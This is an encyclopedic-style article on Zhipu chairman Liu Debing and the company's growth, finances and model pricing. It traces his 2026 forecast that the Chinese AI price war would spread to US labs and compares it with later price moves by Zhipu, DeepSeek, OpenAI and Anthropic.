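# Liu Debing on China's large-model industry and competition with the United States

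## Liu Debing, Zhipu and China's model makers up to 2025

Liu Debing (刘德兵, born 1977) is a Chinese computer engineer and the chairman and co-founder of Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of data and used as the base for many products. Zhipu sells its models under the name GLM, short for General Language Model. The company goes by Z.ai outside China, and its registered English name is Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Liu has spoken publicly about the price war among Chinese model makers, their shortage of computing power, the gap between them and American labs, and the case for countries building their own models.

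China's model makers fall roughly into two groups. Internet companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu can fund their models from older businesses, while independent developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot have little else to sell. The groups overlap somewhat, since Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Zhipu, as have several local government funds, according to China Daily (2026). In 2024 the Chinese market for language models came to only 5.3 billion yuan, most of it from companies and public bodies. Frost & Sullivan, which Zhipu hired for its listing, put Zhipu's share at 6.6%, the largest of any independent developer and the second largest overall.

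Zhipu's revenue grew from 57.4 million yuan in 2022 to 312.4 million in 2024. That year the company spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, about seven times its revenue, and lost nearly 3 billion. Investors covered the loss, and raising money from them has been a large part of Liu's job.

### The three founders

Liu earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Beijing Jiaotong University in 1999 and a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology in 2007, according to *智谱董事长刘德兵年薪1.57亿近营收五分之一 而公司一年亏了46.98亿* (齐, 2026), a profile prompted by his pay. He worked as a research engineer at the Beijing laboratory of Technicolor, a media technology company, then moved to Tsinghua University as a senior engineer. A machine-written English digest at Caixin Global dates that move to 2013. At Tsinghua he also became deputy director of a research centre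 for data on science and technology.

His two co-founders also came from Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. Tang Jie earned his doctorate there in 2006 and later built AMiner, an academic search engine that has served more than 30 million users. Zhang Peng joined the group after a master's degree in 2005. The three founded Zhipu in June 2019, a year before large language models became the obvious thing to work on, and started from the group's research, as the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) also records.

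Caixin's profile *智谱三杰* (2026) lists Tang as chief scientist, Zhang as chief executive and Liu as chairman. Caixin Global summarises their roles as technology for Tang, the commercial side for Zhang and "capital operations" for Liu. This probably understates Liu's role, since 齐 lists his duties as group strategy, business direction and overall management. Liu and Zhang are both executive directors. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Notice of Board Meeting* (2026), which Liu signed, lists three executive directors, and Tang is not among them.

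Liu directly owns about 0.25% of the company, but he and Tang jointly control 36.96% of the votes. His 2025 pay was 157 million yuan, more than a fifth of the company's revenue that year, and all but about 1 million yuan of it was share-based. These interests are relevant when weighing his remarks on the industry's prospects.

This split shows in what each of them discussed publicly. Tang lectured on the models. Zhang Peng covered both models and business. In April 2023 he told Caixin that a network needs 50 to 60 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to count as a large model, and in 2024 he presented GLM-4 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, spoke for the company at the BEYOND Expo trade fair in 2025, as reported in TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025). That left Liu,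 the chairman who looks after strategy and capital, to discuss the industry as investors and officials see it, which he did in 2026.

Very little from Liu himself is on public record before 2026. No text of a speech by him from 2023 to 2025 has been found, including from the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing and the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so the company's positions in those years have to be inferred from what his colleagues said and what Zhipu did.

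### From GPT-3 to coding

In May 2020 the American lab OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Zhipu's founders responded by committing fully to large models. They took part in Wudao 2.0, a Beijing research project that in 2021 produced a model with a record 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. But training cost too much and took too long for Zhipu to build on that model, according to Caixin Global, so the company switched to smaller models of its own design.

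Tang's group published that design, GLM, in 2021. A GPT model learns by predicting each next word from the words before it. GLM instead removes stretches of a passage and trains the network to write them back word by word, using the text on both sides of the gap. The aim was for one network to be good at both understanding a passage and continuing it. The first sizeable GLM model, GLM-10B, dates from December 2021 and had 10 billion parameters.

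Around the same time, the founders changed their minds about model size, concluding that models with more than 100 billion parameters generalise better, meaning they cope with tasks outside their training. To afford to train one, Zhipu bought used graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training, from game developers. GLM-130B followed in August 2022, with 130 billion parameters, and worked in both Chinese and English. Zhipu released it as an open-weight model, so anyone may download and run its trained parameters.

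By the summer of 2022, a three-year-old Chinese company had a model in GPT-3's size class. It seemed to have closed OpenAI's lead, but OpenAI pulled ahead again within months with ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, lecture slides from 2023, Tang conceded that the two releases showed his side's research was still a generation behind. Zhipu released its own chat model, ChatGLM, in March 2023, and new versions in June and October.

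In *GLM*, a Chinese-language talk from 2024, 唐 (Tang) kept the sentence about the generation gap and matched Zhipu's products with OpenAI's: ChatGLM with ChatGPT, CogView with the image generator DALL·E, CodeGeeX with the programming model Codex, and WebGLM with WebGPT. The comparison qualifies the company's frequent claim that it was among the first in China to build a framework independent of GPT. Zhipu used its own training method, but its choice of products looks largely like OpenAI's. GLM-4, from January 2024, fits the pattern too. According to *Zhipu GLM*, the abstract of Zhang's conference talk, the model could take in 128,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process) at once and could use a web browser or other tools without being told when to.

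Zhipu's third turn was toward coding. Caixin Global writes that, after internal discussions, the company chose to concentrate on tools that carry out programming tasks over models that mainly converse. Zhipu had sold a coding model for years, but now its main models also moved toward coding. *'Made-in-Beijing' Large-Scale Model GLM-4.5 Released, Drawing Global Media Attention* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) describes GLM-4.5, released on 28 July 2025, as a base for agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps. The model had 355 billion parameters. GLM-4.6 followed in September with better coding, and in November it ranked first on CodeArena, a public leaderboard for programming. Zhipu also began selling a subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan.

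Coding suited Zhipu because the company wanted steadier income. For most of its history, it had earned its money by installing models on clients' own machines, one project at a time, and its largest clients kept changing. No customer was among its top five in more than one reporting period between 2022 and mid-2025. Coding could bring recurring revenue from programmers who pay every month and from software that calls a model all day. But that business depends on the API price, which is what developers pay to use a model over the internet, and that price collapsed in 2024.

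### The 2024 price war

DeepSeek, a lab owned by a Chinese hedge fund, began the price cuts in early May 2024. It offered its new model V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million tokens of output, far below what rivals charged. The price reflected V2's design, which lowers the cost of each answer by using only a small part of the network for each token and keeping much less data in memory as the model writes.

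Within days, on 11 May, Zhipu cut the price of its entry-level model, GLM-3 Turbo, from 5 yuan per million tokens to 1 yuan. On 15 May ByteDance priced the main version of its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of one of its models from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and within hours Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent followed the next day. On 5 June Zhipu lowered its cheapest price again by offering a small model called GLM-4-Flash at 0.1 yuan per million tokens, one-fiftieth of what GLM-3 Turbo had cost before the May cut.

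Zhang Peng denied that this was simply a price war. His argument was plausible, because if better engineering lowers the cost of producing a token, companies can cut prices without selling at a loss. Alternatively, companies with other income may have accepted losses to gain market share, and Zhipu had to follow. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* allows a rough check, because it separates the cloud business, where API prices apply, from installation on clients' premises. Gross margin here is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, before research spending.

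| | Revenue 2024 (million yuan) | Gross margin 2024 | Revenue 2025 (million yuan) | Gross margin 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 48.5 | 3.3% | 190.4 | 18.9% |
| On clients' premises | 263.9 | 66.0% | 534.0 | 48.8% |

On average, therefore, Zhipu did not sell cloud access below its direct cost in 2024. It came close, because its gross profit on that access was only 1.6 million yuan for the year, less than it spent on research in a day. The average combines the months before and after the price cuts, so some models may well have run at a loss in the second half. These figures cast some doubt on Zhang's denial but don't refute it. Zhipu later wrote that the market was moving away from "a blind price war".

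The table also suggests why Zhipu could join the API price cuts. Cloud services made up 15.5% of its revenue in 2024, and the other 84.5% came from installations, which the cuts did not directly affect. Accepting lower margins on cloud services to win developers was therefore a tolerable risk. The risk would have been much greater for a company that depended on API sales, which is what Zhipu was trying to become.

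In 2025 Zhipu's cloud revenue nearly quadrupled and its cloud margin recovered, which the company attributed to more efficient computing, larger scale and higher prices. The bet on coding looked promising at the end of the year, but almost three quarters of revenue still came from installations. The margin on installations had dropped by 17 percentage points because projects needed more staff and other resources to deliver.

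### The Entity List

In May 2024, while model prices were falling in China, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 15 January 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Zhipu and a number of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially harm its business.

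The list requires anyone supplying a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to get a license, and officials refuse licenses for Zhipu by default. The rules also cover some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. They do not stop Zhipu from selling its models, in the United States or elsewhere, or people from downloading the open-weight ones.

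The United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all of China since October 2022, so the listing mainly affected Zhipu's access to less powerful chips, servers and software that other Chinese companies could still buy.

A company facing such a barrier can rent computers instead of buying them, and Zhipu was already moving toward renting. In 2023 four of its five largest suppliers sold it computing hardware. In 2024 only one did, and in the first half of 2025 all five sold computing services. Its capital spending fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025. The shift began before Zhipu was put on the Entity List in January 2025, so the listing cannot be the whole explanation, though it gave Zhipu a strong reason not to go back to buying hardware.

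Despite the listing, the company released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 that year and more than doubled its revenue. It is harder to know whether the models would have been better with unrestricted access to American hardware. Renting computing power left Zhipu dependent on how much capacity Chinese cloud companies could spare and what they charged for it. Its cost of sales tripled in 2025, mainly because of computing fees.

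## January 2026: what Liu said when Zhipu went public

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The company sold 37,419,500 new shares at HK$116.20 each and raised just over HK$4.3 billion (about US$560 million), according to *Knowledge Atlas Technology Global Offering and HK Listing* (2026), a notice from Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised the listing's sponsor. The new shares made up about 8.5% of the company, which the sale valued at about HK$51 billion.

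Local investors applied for more than 1,100 times the shares set aside for them. The number is less impressive than it looks, because eleven "cornerstone" investors, including Beijing state funds and large insurers, had committed to buying almost 70% of the offering before the public sale opened. On the first morning the price briefly fell below the offer price of HK$116.20 (Caixin Global, *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut*, 2026). It closed at HK$130.60, up 12.4% (Lv, *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, 2026).

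### Liu's statements

Qubit's *The first stock of global big models, Zhipu Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026) reports that at the ceremony Liu called it an honour for Zhipu to represent China's large models. He also said that the company's initial, Z, the last letter of the alphabet, stands for an ultimate state, which Zhipu hopes to reach in intelligence through its work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks). The company was more cautious with investors, warning them that AGI was at an early stage and might not arrive.

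Liu gave a second statement to Cyberport, a technology park owned by the Hong Kong government, where Zhipu had opened an office in 2025. In Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), he thanked the government and said the park helped Zhipu reach global capital and leading researchers.

Liu discussed prices in an interview with Bloomberg, which published its report that day under the headline "China's Zhipu Says AI Price War Will Spread Internationally". CGTN, the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, quotes part of what he told Bloomberg TV. Liu said that "hyper-competition" in China had already pushed prices down and that users abroad would come to recognise the value on offer. He called charging one-seventh of what rivals charge "a clear advantage the world can't ignore".

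The reports paraphrase Liu's forecast. According to CGTN, he said American companies would eventually have to join the same profit-sacrificing competition as Chinese ones. Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026) also says he expects his US peers to be forced into a price war. The Gentle Light's short news digest, *China's Zhipu says AI price war could spread internationally*, uses the weaker "could". All three describe price competition spreading beyond China, but none reports Liu giving a date or saying how far American prices would fall.

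Liu also said that profit was not a priority and that Zhipu was concentrating on progress toward AGI, according to CGTN. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, writes instead that the company cared less about profitability than about "proliferation", or getting its models into wide use. These two aims compete for money and chips, since chips used to serve customers can't train the next model at the same time. Zhipu favoured research in its plans for the listing money, assigning 70% of the net proceeds to developing models and only 10% to the platform through which it sells them.

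Liu told Tencent Technology, a Chinese news site, that the listing was a "real-world validation" of whether Zhipu's technology could succeed commercially. Xu quotes the remark in *MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions*. It is consistent with putting AGI before profit if Liu meant that customers must be willing to pay, not that their payments must cover the research. By that standard, revenue is the measure to watch for now, while shareholders fund the research costs it doesn't cover.

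At an awards evening on 29 January, Liu said that GLM-4.7, Zhipu's flagship model at the time, ranked among the world's leading models, and he stressed long-term independent research. His claim about the ranking was reasonable. According to Qubit, GLM-4.7 placed first among both open-weight and Chinese models, though not overall, on the AA Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. It also ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Code Arena, where people compare models' programming work without knowing which model produced it.

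### The argument behind the price forecast

Liu did not set out his reasoning in steps. For the forecast to come true in the way he described, four things have to hold:

- Chinese models are close enough in quality to American ones.
- Buyers can switch.
- Chinese companies can keep their prices low.
- American labs respond to losing customers by cutting prices.

The Code Arena result is fairly good evidence of quality in programming, but weaker evidence of quality on long jobs, where a model has to work for hours without going wrong. Two days after the listing, Tang and other speakers at a Tsinghua summit warned about the gap with the best American models (Caixin Global, *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, 2026).

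A cheaper model can compete without matching a better one if buyers find it good enough for the price, and that depends a lot on how they pay. Zhipu's coding subscription cost as little as 20 yuan a month, just under US$3, against about US$20 for Anthropic's Claude. A programmer who earns US$50 an hour makes the US$17 difference in about twenty minutes, so the more expensive model is worth it if it saves even half an hour more a month. But a software company that sends billions of tokens through an API saves more the more tokens it uses. Pressure on American prices should therefore appear in APIs before it appears in subscriptions for professionals.

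Developers who use a model through an API can often switch to another by changing a few settings, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through one connection. Qubit reports that GLM was among the ten most used models on OpenRouter, and that more than 50 overseas platforms, including Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, had built it in. By late 2025 the coding plan had 150,000 paying developers in 184 countries, according to CGTN.

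Zhipu's income from abroad was still tiny. In the first half of 2025, foreign clients paid it 18.8 million yuan for installed models, nearly all from Malaysia and Singapore. Such clients don't choose a supplier the way a programmer chooses a subscription. Some American companies may also avoid sending their code to a business on the Entity List, even though the list doesn't forbid it. In January, Liu had evidence that individual developers would try a cheap Chinese model, but much less evidence that large American customers would switch to one.

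### Was 20 yuan the real price?

The one-seventh figure depends on the 20-yuan plan, and 20 yuan was probably an introductory price. On 12 February, DoNews, a Chinese technology site, reported that Zhipu was ending a discount on first purchases of the coding plan and raising its prices by at least 30%. So new customers could get a discount when Liu spoke, but the notice does not identify 20 yuan as the discounted price.

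CGTN's figures support the same conclusion. It puts the plan's annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription income scaled up to a full year, at more than 100 million yuan. Across 150,000 subscribers, that is at least 667 yuan a year each, or about 56 yuan a month, nearly three times the price in Liu's comparison. Part of the difference must come from people on more expensive versions of the plan, so the average does not show what the cheapest version cost after the first purchase. Zhipu was still cheap, but "one-seventh" describes its lowest price, not what it usually earned per subscriber.

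### Could Zhipu afford it?

When Liu made his forecast, the latest accounts open to investors covered the first half of 2025.

| First half of 2025 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 190.9 |
| Gross profit | 95.4 |
| Research and development | 1,594.7 |
| Net loss | 2,357.9 |
| Cash at the end of June | 2,552.0 |

For every yuan of revenue, Zhipu spent 8.4 yuan on research and lost more than 12 yuan. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) makes the same comparison for Zhipu and MiniMax, a Chinese rival that listed a day later. About 429 million yuan of Zhipu's loss involved no cash and came from changes in the book value of earlier investors' shares, an item that ended with the listing.

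CGTN attributes all of the revenue to "model as a service", which usually means selling a model by subscription or API. Zhipu also uses the label for models it installs on clients' own machines. Cloud sales, the part where low API prices matter, brought in only 29.1 million yuan, or 15% of the total. Revenue had more than quadrupled from a year earlier, but over nine-tenths of the increase came from installations. The growth in these accounts therefore did not come from the low-price strategy Liu was describing.

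Zhipu's losses came mainly from training models rather than from low prices. Its cloud business had a gross margin of −0.4%, down from 76.1% in 2022, so on average it sold access for almost exactly what it cost to provide, with a shortfall of about 116,000 yuan in six months. Computing fees alone made up about 1.15 billion yuan of its research spending, according to a machine-written digest at Caixin Global. Even without any research spending, though, Zhipu would have had an operating loss of about 300 million yuan, because marketing and administration cost four times as much as it earned in gross profit.

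Zhipu was using up 327 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the 8.9 billion yuan it had available at the end of October, including short-term investments and bank loans it could still draw on, would have lasted about 27 months. The 2.55 billion in cash that CGTN mentions would have lasted less than eight months, but counting only cash understates what the company could spend. The listing added HK$4,173 million after costs, according to the broker uSMART, or roughly 3.75 billion yuan, enough for another eleven months.

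Altogether, Zhipu had enough money to last a little over three years from October 2025, provided its spending stayed flat. But the monthly rate was already 68% higher than the 2024 average, and if it doubled, the money would last about nineteen months. According to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025), the share of the proceeds set aside for research, about 2.6 billion yuan, was supposed to last from 2026 to 2028. At the pace of early 2025, it would last about ten months. Zhipu would need either much more revenue or more money from investors well before 2028.

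The cloud business was doing better than investors could yet see. Subtracting the first half from the full-year accounts gives a cloud margin of about 22% for the second half of 2025, when GLM-4.5 and the coding plan were on sale. Zhipu could evidently sell cheaply and still cover its direct costs, at least for a few months.

It is less clear whether Zhipu could keep doing so as customers moved to agents. Liu had told Bloomberg that the company would repeat China's success in selling good products at affordable prices. Ivy Yang, a consultant quoted by The Wire China, thinks the comparison with online retailers such as Shein and Temu is failing, and describes "the illusion of cheap AI". Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, estimates in the same article that agents can raise the infrastructure cost of each user by 10 to 100 times. This is a serious problem for a plan with a fixed monthly fee, because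 the heaviest users cost the most to serve.

Still, Liu's forecast could come true even if Zhipu ran out of money. Alibaba and other companies with older businesses to support them could keep Chinese prices low for longer than Zhipu could, and low prices from any of them would put pressure on American labs.

### Would American labs cut their prices?

Liu based his expectations for markets abroad on what had happened in China. API prices in China fell by 92% in 2024, according to China Innovation Watch. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, cites Bloomberg as reporting that Zhipu cut its own prices by about 85%. The large Chinese companies had matched each other's price cuts partly because their models were similar.

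American labs had more choices. A lab with a clearly better model can keep its price and let the most price-sensitive customers leave. It can also cut the price of only its small models, which compete with the cheap Chinese ones. And if demand already exceeds what its computers can serve, a price cut brings in customers it can't handle. The journalist Liu Sha's *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026) describes cuts that OpenAI announced in August 2026, but these aren't enough to confirm the forecast, because better engineering would probably bring prices down somewhat even without Chinese competition. Stronger evidence would be a price cut to a model already on sale, made soon after customers began leaving for a cheaper rival.

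A price war abroad would also threaten the advantage Liu was promoting. If American companies cut their prices, Zhipu would have to cut its own again to keep charging one-seventh as much. Xu puts Zhipu's value after the listing at about US$9 billion, compared with roughly US$350 billion for Anthropic and US$500 billion for OpenAI. The American companies could raise far more money to cover losses, so a long price war might hurt Zhipu first.

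Liu was chairman of a company on its first day of trading and was paid mostly in its shares, so he had an interest in how investors took his remarks. They could see from the accounts that the cloud business made no gross profit, and he offered a flattering explanation, that the low prices were a weapon and rivals would soon have the same thin margins. But the forecast wasn't just promotion, because a chairman who only wanted to lift the share price would be unlikely to predict a worldwide price war. His description of competition in China matched what had happened there in 2024, but he had much less evidence for his confidence about the rest of the world.

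## Prices after the forecast, February to December 2026

On 12 February, five weeks after Liu predicted that the price war would spread abroad, his company, Zhipu, raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30%. *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026) reports that existing subscribers kept their old price and that Zhipu attributed the increase to rapid growth in users. According to The Wire China, Zhipu also said it had to invest more in computing power and its models to maintain the service.

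API prices rose faster. By the end of March Zhipu was charging 83% more than at the end of 2025, according to the annual results that Liu signed for Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it still had more demand than it could serve. Zhipu raised prices again in April with GLM-5.1. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) puts the increase at 10%, and the broker Longport gives 8% to 17%, measured against the GLM-5 Turbo variant. The increase over the standard GLM-5 was about 40%.

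### Why Zhipu charged more

Zhang Peng said at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 27 March that an agent working through a task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a model answering a simple question.

This explains the subscription increase better than the API one. Heavier use reduces the margin on a fixed monthly fee, but API customers pay for every token, so heavier use already brings in more money. Heavier use raises the price per token only when chips are scarce, as they were in China that spring. In March, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud raised their computing prices by around 30% within ten days, according to Open Forum's *Will Chinese models win the AI price war?*. Zhipu rents much of its computing power, so increases like these probably raised its costs. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also began charging more for AI services in late March.

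Zhipu's description of its prices changed too. In January, Liu presented the low price as the company's advantage. The annual results describe selling tokens abroad as "not about low-price competition" but about high quality at competitive prices. Liu signed the results as chairman but may not have chosen the wording, so it is better evidence of the company's position than of a change in his own view.

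### What happened to one-seventh

If a Zhipu product costs one-seventh (14.3%) of a rival's price, a 30% increase raises that share to 18.6%, which is between a sixth and a fifth. This assumes that the rival's price stays the same, that the buyer pays the full increase and that both products still include the same amount of use.

So the February increase alone left Zhipu far cheaper. The later changes to the coding plan mattered much more. When Zhipu reopened subscriptions on 31 July, the cheapest version, Lite, cost 118 yuan a month (凤凰网科技, *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归*, 2026), up from 49 yuan earlier in the year (金融界, *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍*, 2026). The middle version, Pro, rose from 149 to 538 yuan, and the largest, Max, from 469 to 1,078.

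Zhipu's cheapest plan, at 118 yuan, cost about US$17.60 at August's exchange rate. If Claude's cheapest paid plan still cost US$20, as it did in January, Zhipu's had risen from one-seventh of Claude's price to almost nine-tenths. The comparison is rough, because Zhipu's new plan measures use in credits and the two subscriptions don't buy the same amount of work. Until mid-August, Zhipu also offered 20% off quarterly subscriptions and 30% off annual ones. Even so, the "clear advantage" Liu described had largely disappeared for the product he used to illustrate it.

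Zhipu's API kept more of its discount. In February, GLM-5 cost US$3.20 per million output tokens, about 13% of the US$25 charged for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. By July, GLM-5.2 cost US$4.40, according to Gordon (2026) in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. That was just under 18% of the price of Opus 4.8, which was still US$25.

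List prices also overstate Zhipu's price advantage somewhat, because GLM-5.2 tends to use more tokens on complex tasks than comparable Western models. Open Forum cites a test by the research company Artificial Analysis, which gave leading models 657 office and administrative tasks. The total bill was US$270 for Zhipu's model and nearly US$1,000 for Opus 4.8. Zhipu's model therefore cost about 27% as much as Anthropic's, rather than the 18% that list prices suggested.

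### DeepSeek's cut and its reversal

By contrast, DeepSeek lowered its prices that spring. It launched V4 Pro on 24 April at US$3.48 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged US$30 for GPT-5.5. In May it made a 75% cut to its API prices permanent, which brought V4 Pro's output price down to US$0.87.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted in The Wire China, thinks DeepSeek may be an outlier. DeepSeek still gets most of its money from its founder's hedge fund, so it faces less pressure to make a profit than Zhipu, which has public shareholders.

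On 17 August, DeepSeek introduced peak and off-peak rates and raised its API charges by between 50% and 1,100%, depending on the item, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱 VS Deepseek，两条分叉的自进化树* (2026). If it had cut every charge by 75% in May, the new charges ranged from 37.5% of their April level to three times that level.

Moonshot charged US$15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, released on 16 July, more than three times the price of GLM-5.2. At the end of August, however, Mo and Baptista (2026) listed Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance among the rivals cutting prices.

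Zhipu did not change the price of its flagship when it released GLM-5.3 that month, but it added a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash. A September notice from the reseller APIYI, *glm-5.3 and glm-5.3-flash Are Live* (2026), lists prices of about US$4.40 per million output tokens for the flagship and US$0.50 for Flash. Zhipu says Flash outperforms GLM-5.2, which would make the level of performance it offered in June available at roughly a tenth of the price.

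### OpenAI and Anthropic

By July some large American customers were switching to Chinese models, a shift that Liu's forecast depended on. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. In one week that month, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter, according to Gordon. That figure probably overstates their share of the whole American market, since developers go to OpenRouter partly to compare suppliers.

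On 30 July, two weeks after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI cut the prices of two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The cuts came only three weeks after the models' release, while price cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI cut the price of Sol, the most powerful version, on 21 August, as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The earlier prices below are calculated from the announced percentage cuts.

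| GPT-5.6 version | Date of cut | Output price before (US$ per million tokens) | Output price after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 30 July | 6.00 | 1.20 | 80% |
| Terra | 30 July | 15.00 | 12.00 | 20% |
| Sol | 21 August | 30.00 | 20.00 | 33% |

The evidence that Anthropic cut prices is weaker. It released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes this as part of a price war over customers who were switching to Chinese models. But according to VentureBeat's *AI price wars*, Opus 5 cost the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so customers got a better model for the same price, as is normal when a lab releases a new version. Forkast reports that Anthropic also planned to raise the price of its smaller Sonnet 5 by 50% after an introductory offer ended on 31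 August.

### What caused the American cuts?

OpenAI credits better engineering. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol helped rewrite the software that runs the models, which lowered the cost of serving Sol by 20%, and that experiments Sol designed and ran made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate and apply equally to all three versions, they lower the cost of a token by about 30%.

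That would pay for Terra's 20% price cut, but not for most of Luna's 80% cut. OpenAI may have made other savings on Luna that it didn't itemise, or it may have had a wide profit margin to reduce. It may also have decided to earn very little on the model, which would be close to what Liu predicted. OpenAI has not published the costs needed to tell which explanation is right.

The new prices hint at which rivals OpenAI had in mind. Luna had cost more than GLM-5.2 and now cost about a quarter as much, not far above DeepSeek's price at the time. Sol went from US$5 above Opus 5 to US$5 below it, but still cost more than four times as much as Zhipu's flagship. Chinese competition is therefore a good explanation for the Luna cut, but rivalry with Anthropic better explains the cut to Sol.

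Even in Luna's case, though, some of the cheap competition was American. On 9 July Meta had announced a model priced at US$4.25 per million output tokens, and Google had just released two inexpensive models. The Decoder also mentions that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives. Some of these companies may have been responding to Chinese prices, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from China.

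### Zhipu's first half

Zhipu published its results for the first half of 2026 on 31 August under its new English name, Z.AI Co., in *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Revenue was 953.9 million yuan, up 399.7% from a year earlier. Cloud sales, the part of the business that API prices affect, grew from 29.1 million yuan to 825.2 million and made up 86.5% of the total, while revenue from installations fell by a fifth.

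Zhipu's net loss was 2.07 billion yuan, 12% smaller than a year before, mostly because the accounting charge on early investors' shares had ended. Excluding that charge, share-based pay and listing costs, the loss grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion, and research spending was still more than twice revenue. The company had 4 billion yuan in cash at the end of June, but its bank loans had more than tripled in six months, to 2.2 billion.

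Zhipu's managers put its annual recurring revenue, calculated as twelve times August's sales, at US$1.6 billion, up from US$1 billion in early July, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). That implies August sales of about 900 million yuan, almost as much as in the whole first half. Mo and Baptista cite a J.P. Morgan note putting analysts' expectations for the full year at 5 billion yuan. Five months at August's rate, added to first-half sales, would be enough to reach that. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed US$65 billion by the end of July, about forty times Zhipu's.

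Zhipu wrote that this growth "did not come at the expense of price". By its figures, the average API price had risen by about 101% since the beginning of the year, while customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens. August's 900 million yuan was about 33 times the average of 27 million a month for cloud sales in the second half of 2025. If both of Zhipu's figures described what customers paid, monthly revenue should have grown about eightyfold.

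The periods don't match exactly, but the difference between them is too small to explain the gap. Zhipu probably earned no more per token in August than before the increases, and perhaps a little less. The 101% may refer to list prices, while much of the growth came from tokens that bring in less, such as those used under subscriptions.

Zhipu's claim about costs has a similar problem. The company says the cost of producing a token fell by 80% from the beginning of the year. Since prices also doubled, the cloud margin should have risen sharply, but it was 24.6% for the half-year, only slightly above the figure of about 22% in late 2025. Some of the savings may have come too late to affect the first half. The margin is the better guide to whether Zhipu could afford low prices, and it suggests that the company could cover the direct cost of its cloud services but fell far short of covering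 the cost of research.

On 23 November Zhipu opened GLM-5.4 to all users of its coding plans and gave those on the newer plans 1.5 times the quota for that model, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). If the monthly fee stayed the same, a subscriber on a newer plan who used the full quota paid a third less per unit of use.

### How the forecast held up

Liu was right that American labs would come under pressure to cut prices. The best evidence is OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna, a model already on sale. The cut came soon after a strong Chinese release, while American companies were moving work to cheaper Chinese models. In January there was little reason to be confident that this would happen within seven months.

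Liu's account of how the price gap would narrow has held up less well. He expected American companies to join Chinese ones in sacrificing profit, but Anthropic held the price of its Opus models, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave up profit on Luna or passed on savings. Some of the narrowing came from the Chinese side, as Zhipu doubled its list prices and brought its cheapest subscription close to American prices.

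The forecast fits small models best. Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash made capable AI much cheaper within a month of each other, and Chinese and American companies were competing for the same high-volume work. 2026 looked less like a price war for the most capable models. Zhipu charged more than it had in January, and OpenAI's only price cut to Sol began as a temporary offer.

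## Compute, the gap with US labs and national strategy in 2026

In a call on the evening of 31 August, after Zhipu published its half-year results, analysts asked whether the company could still build new models or only refine an old one. Liu's answers are the fullest record of his views after January. There is no known speech by him at the 2026 Zhongguancun Forum or World AI Conference.

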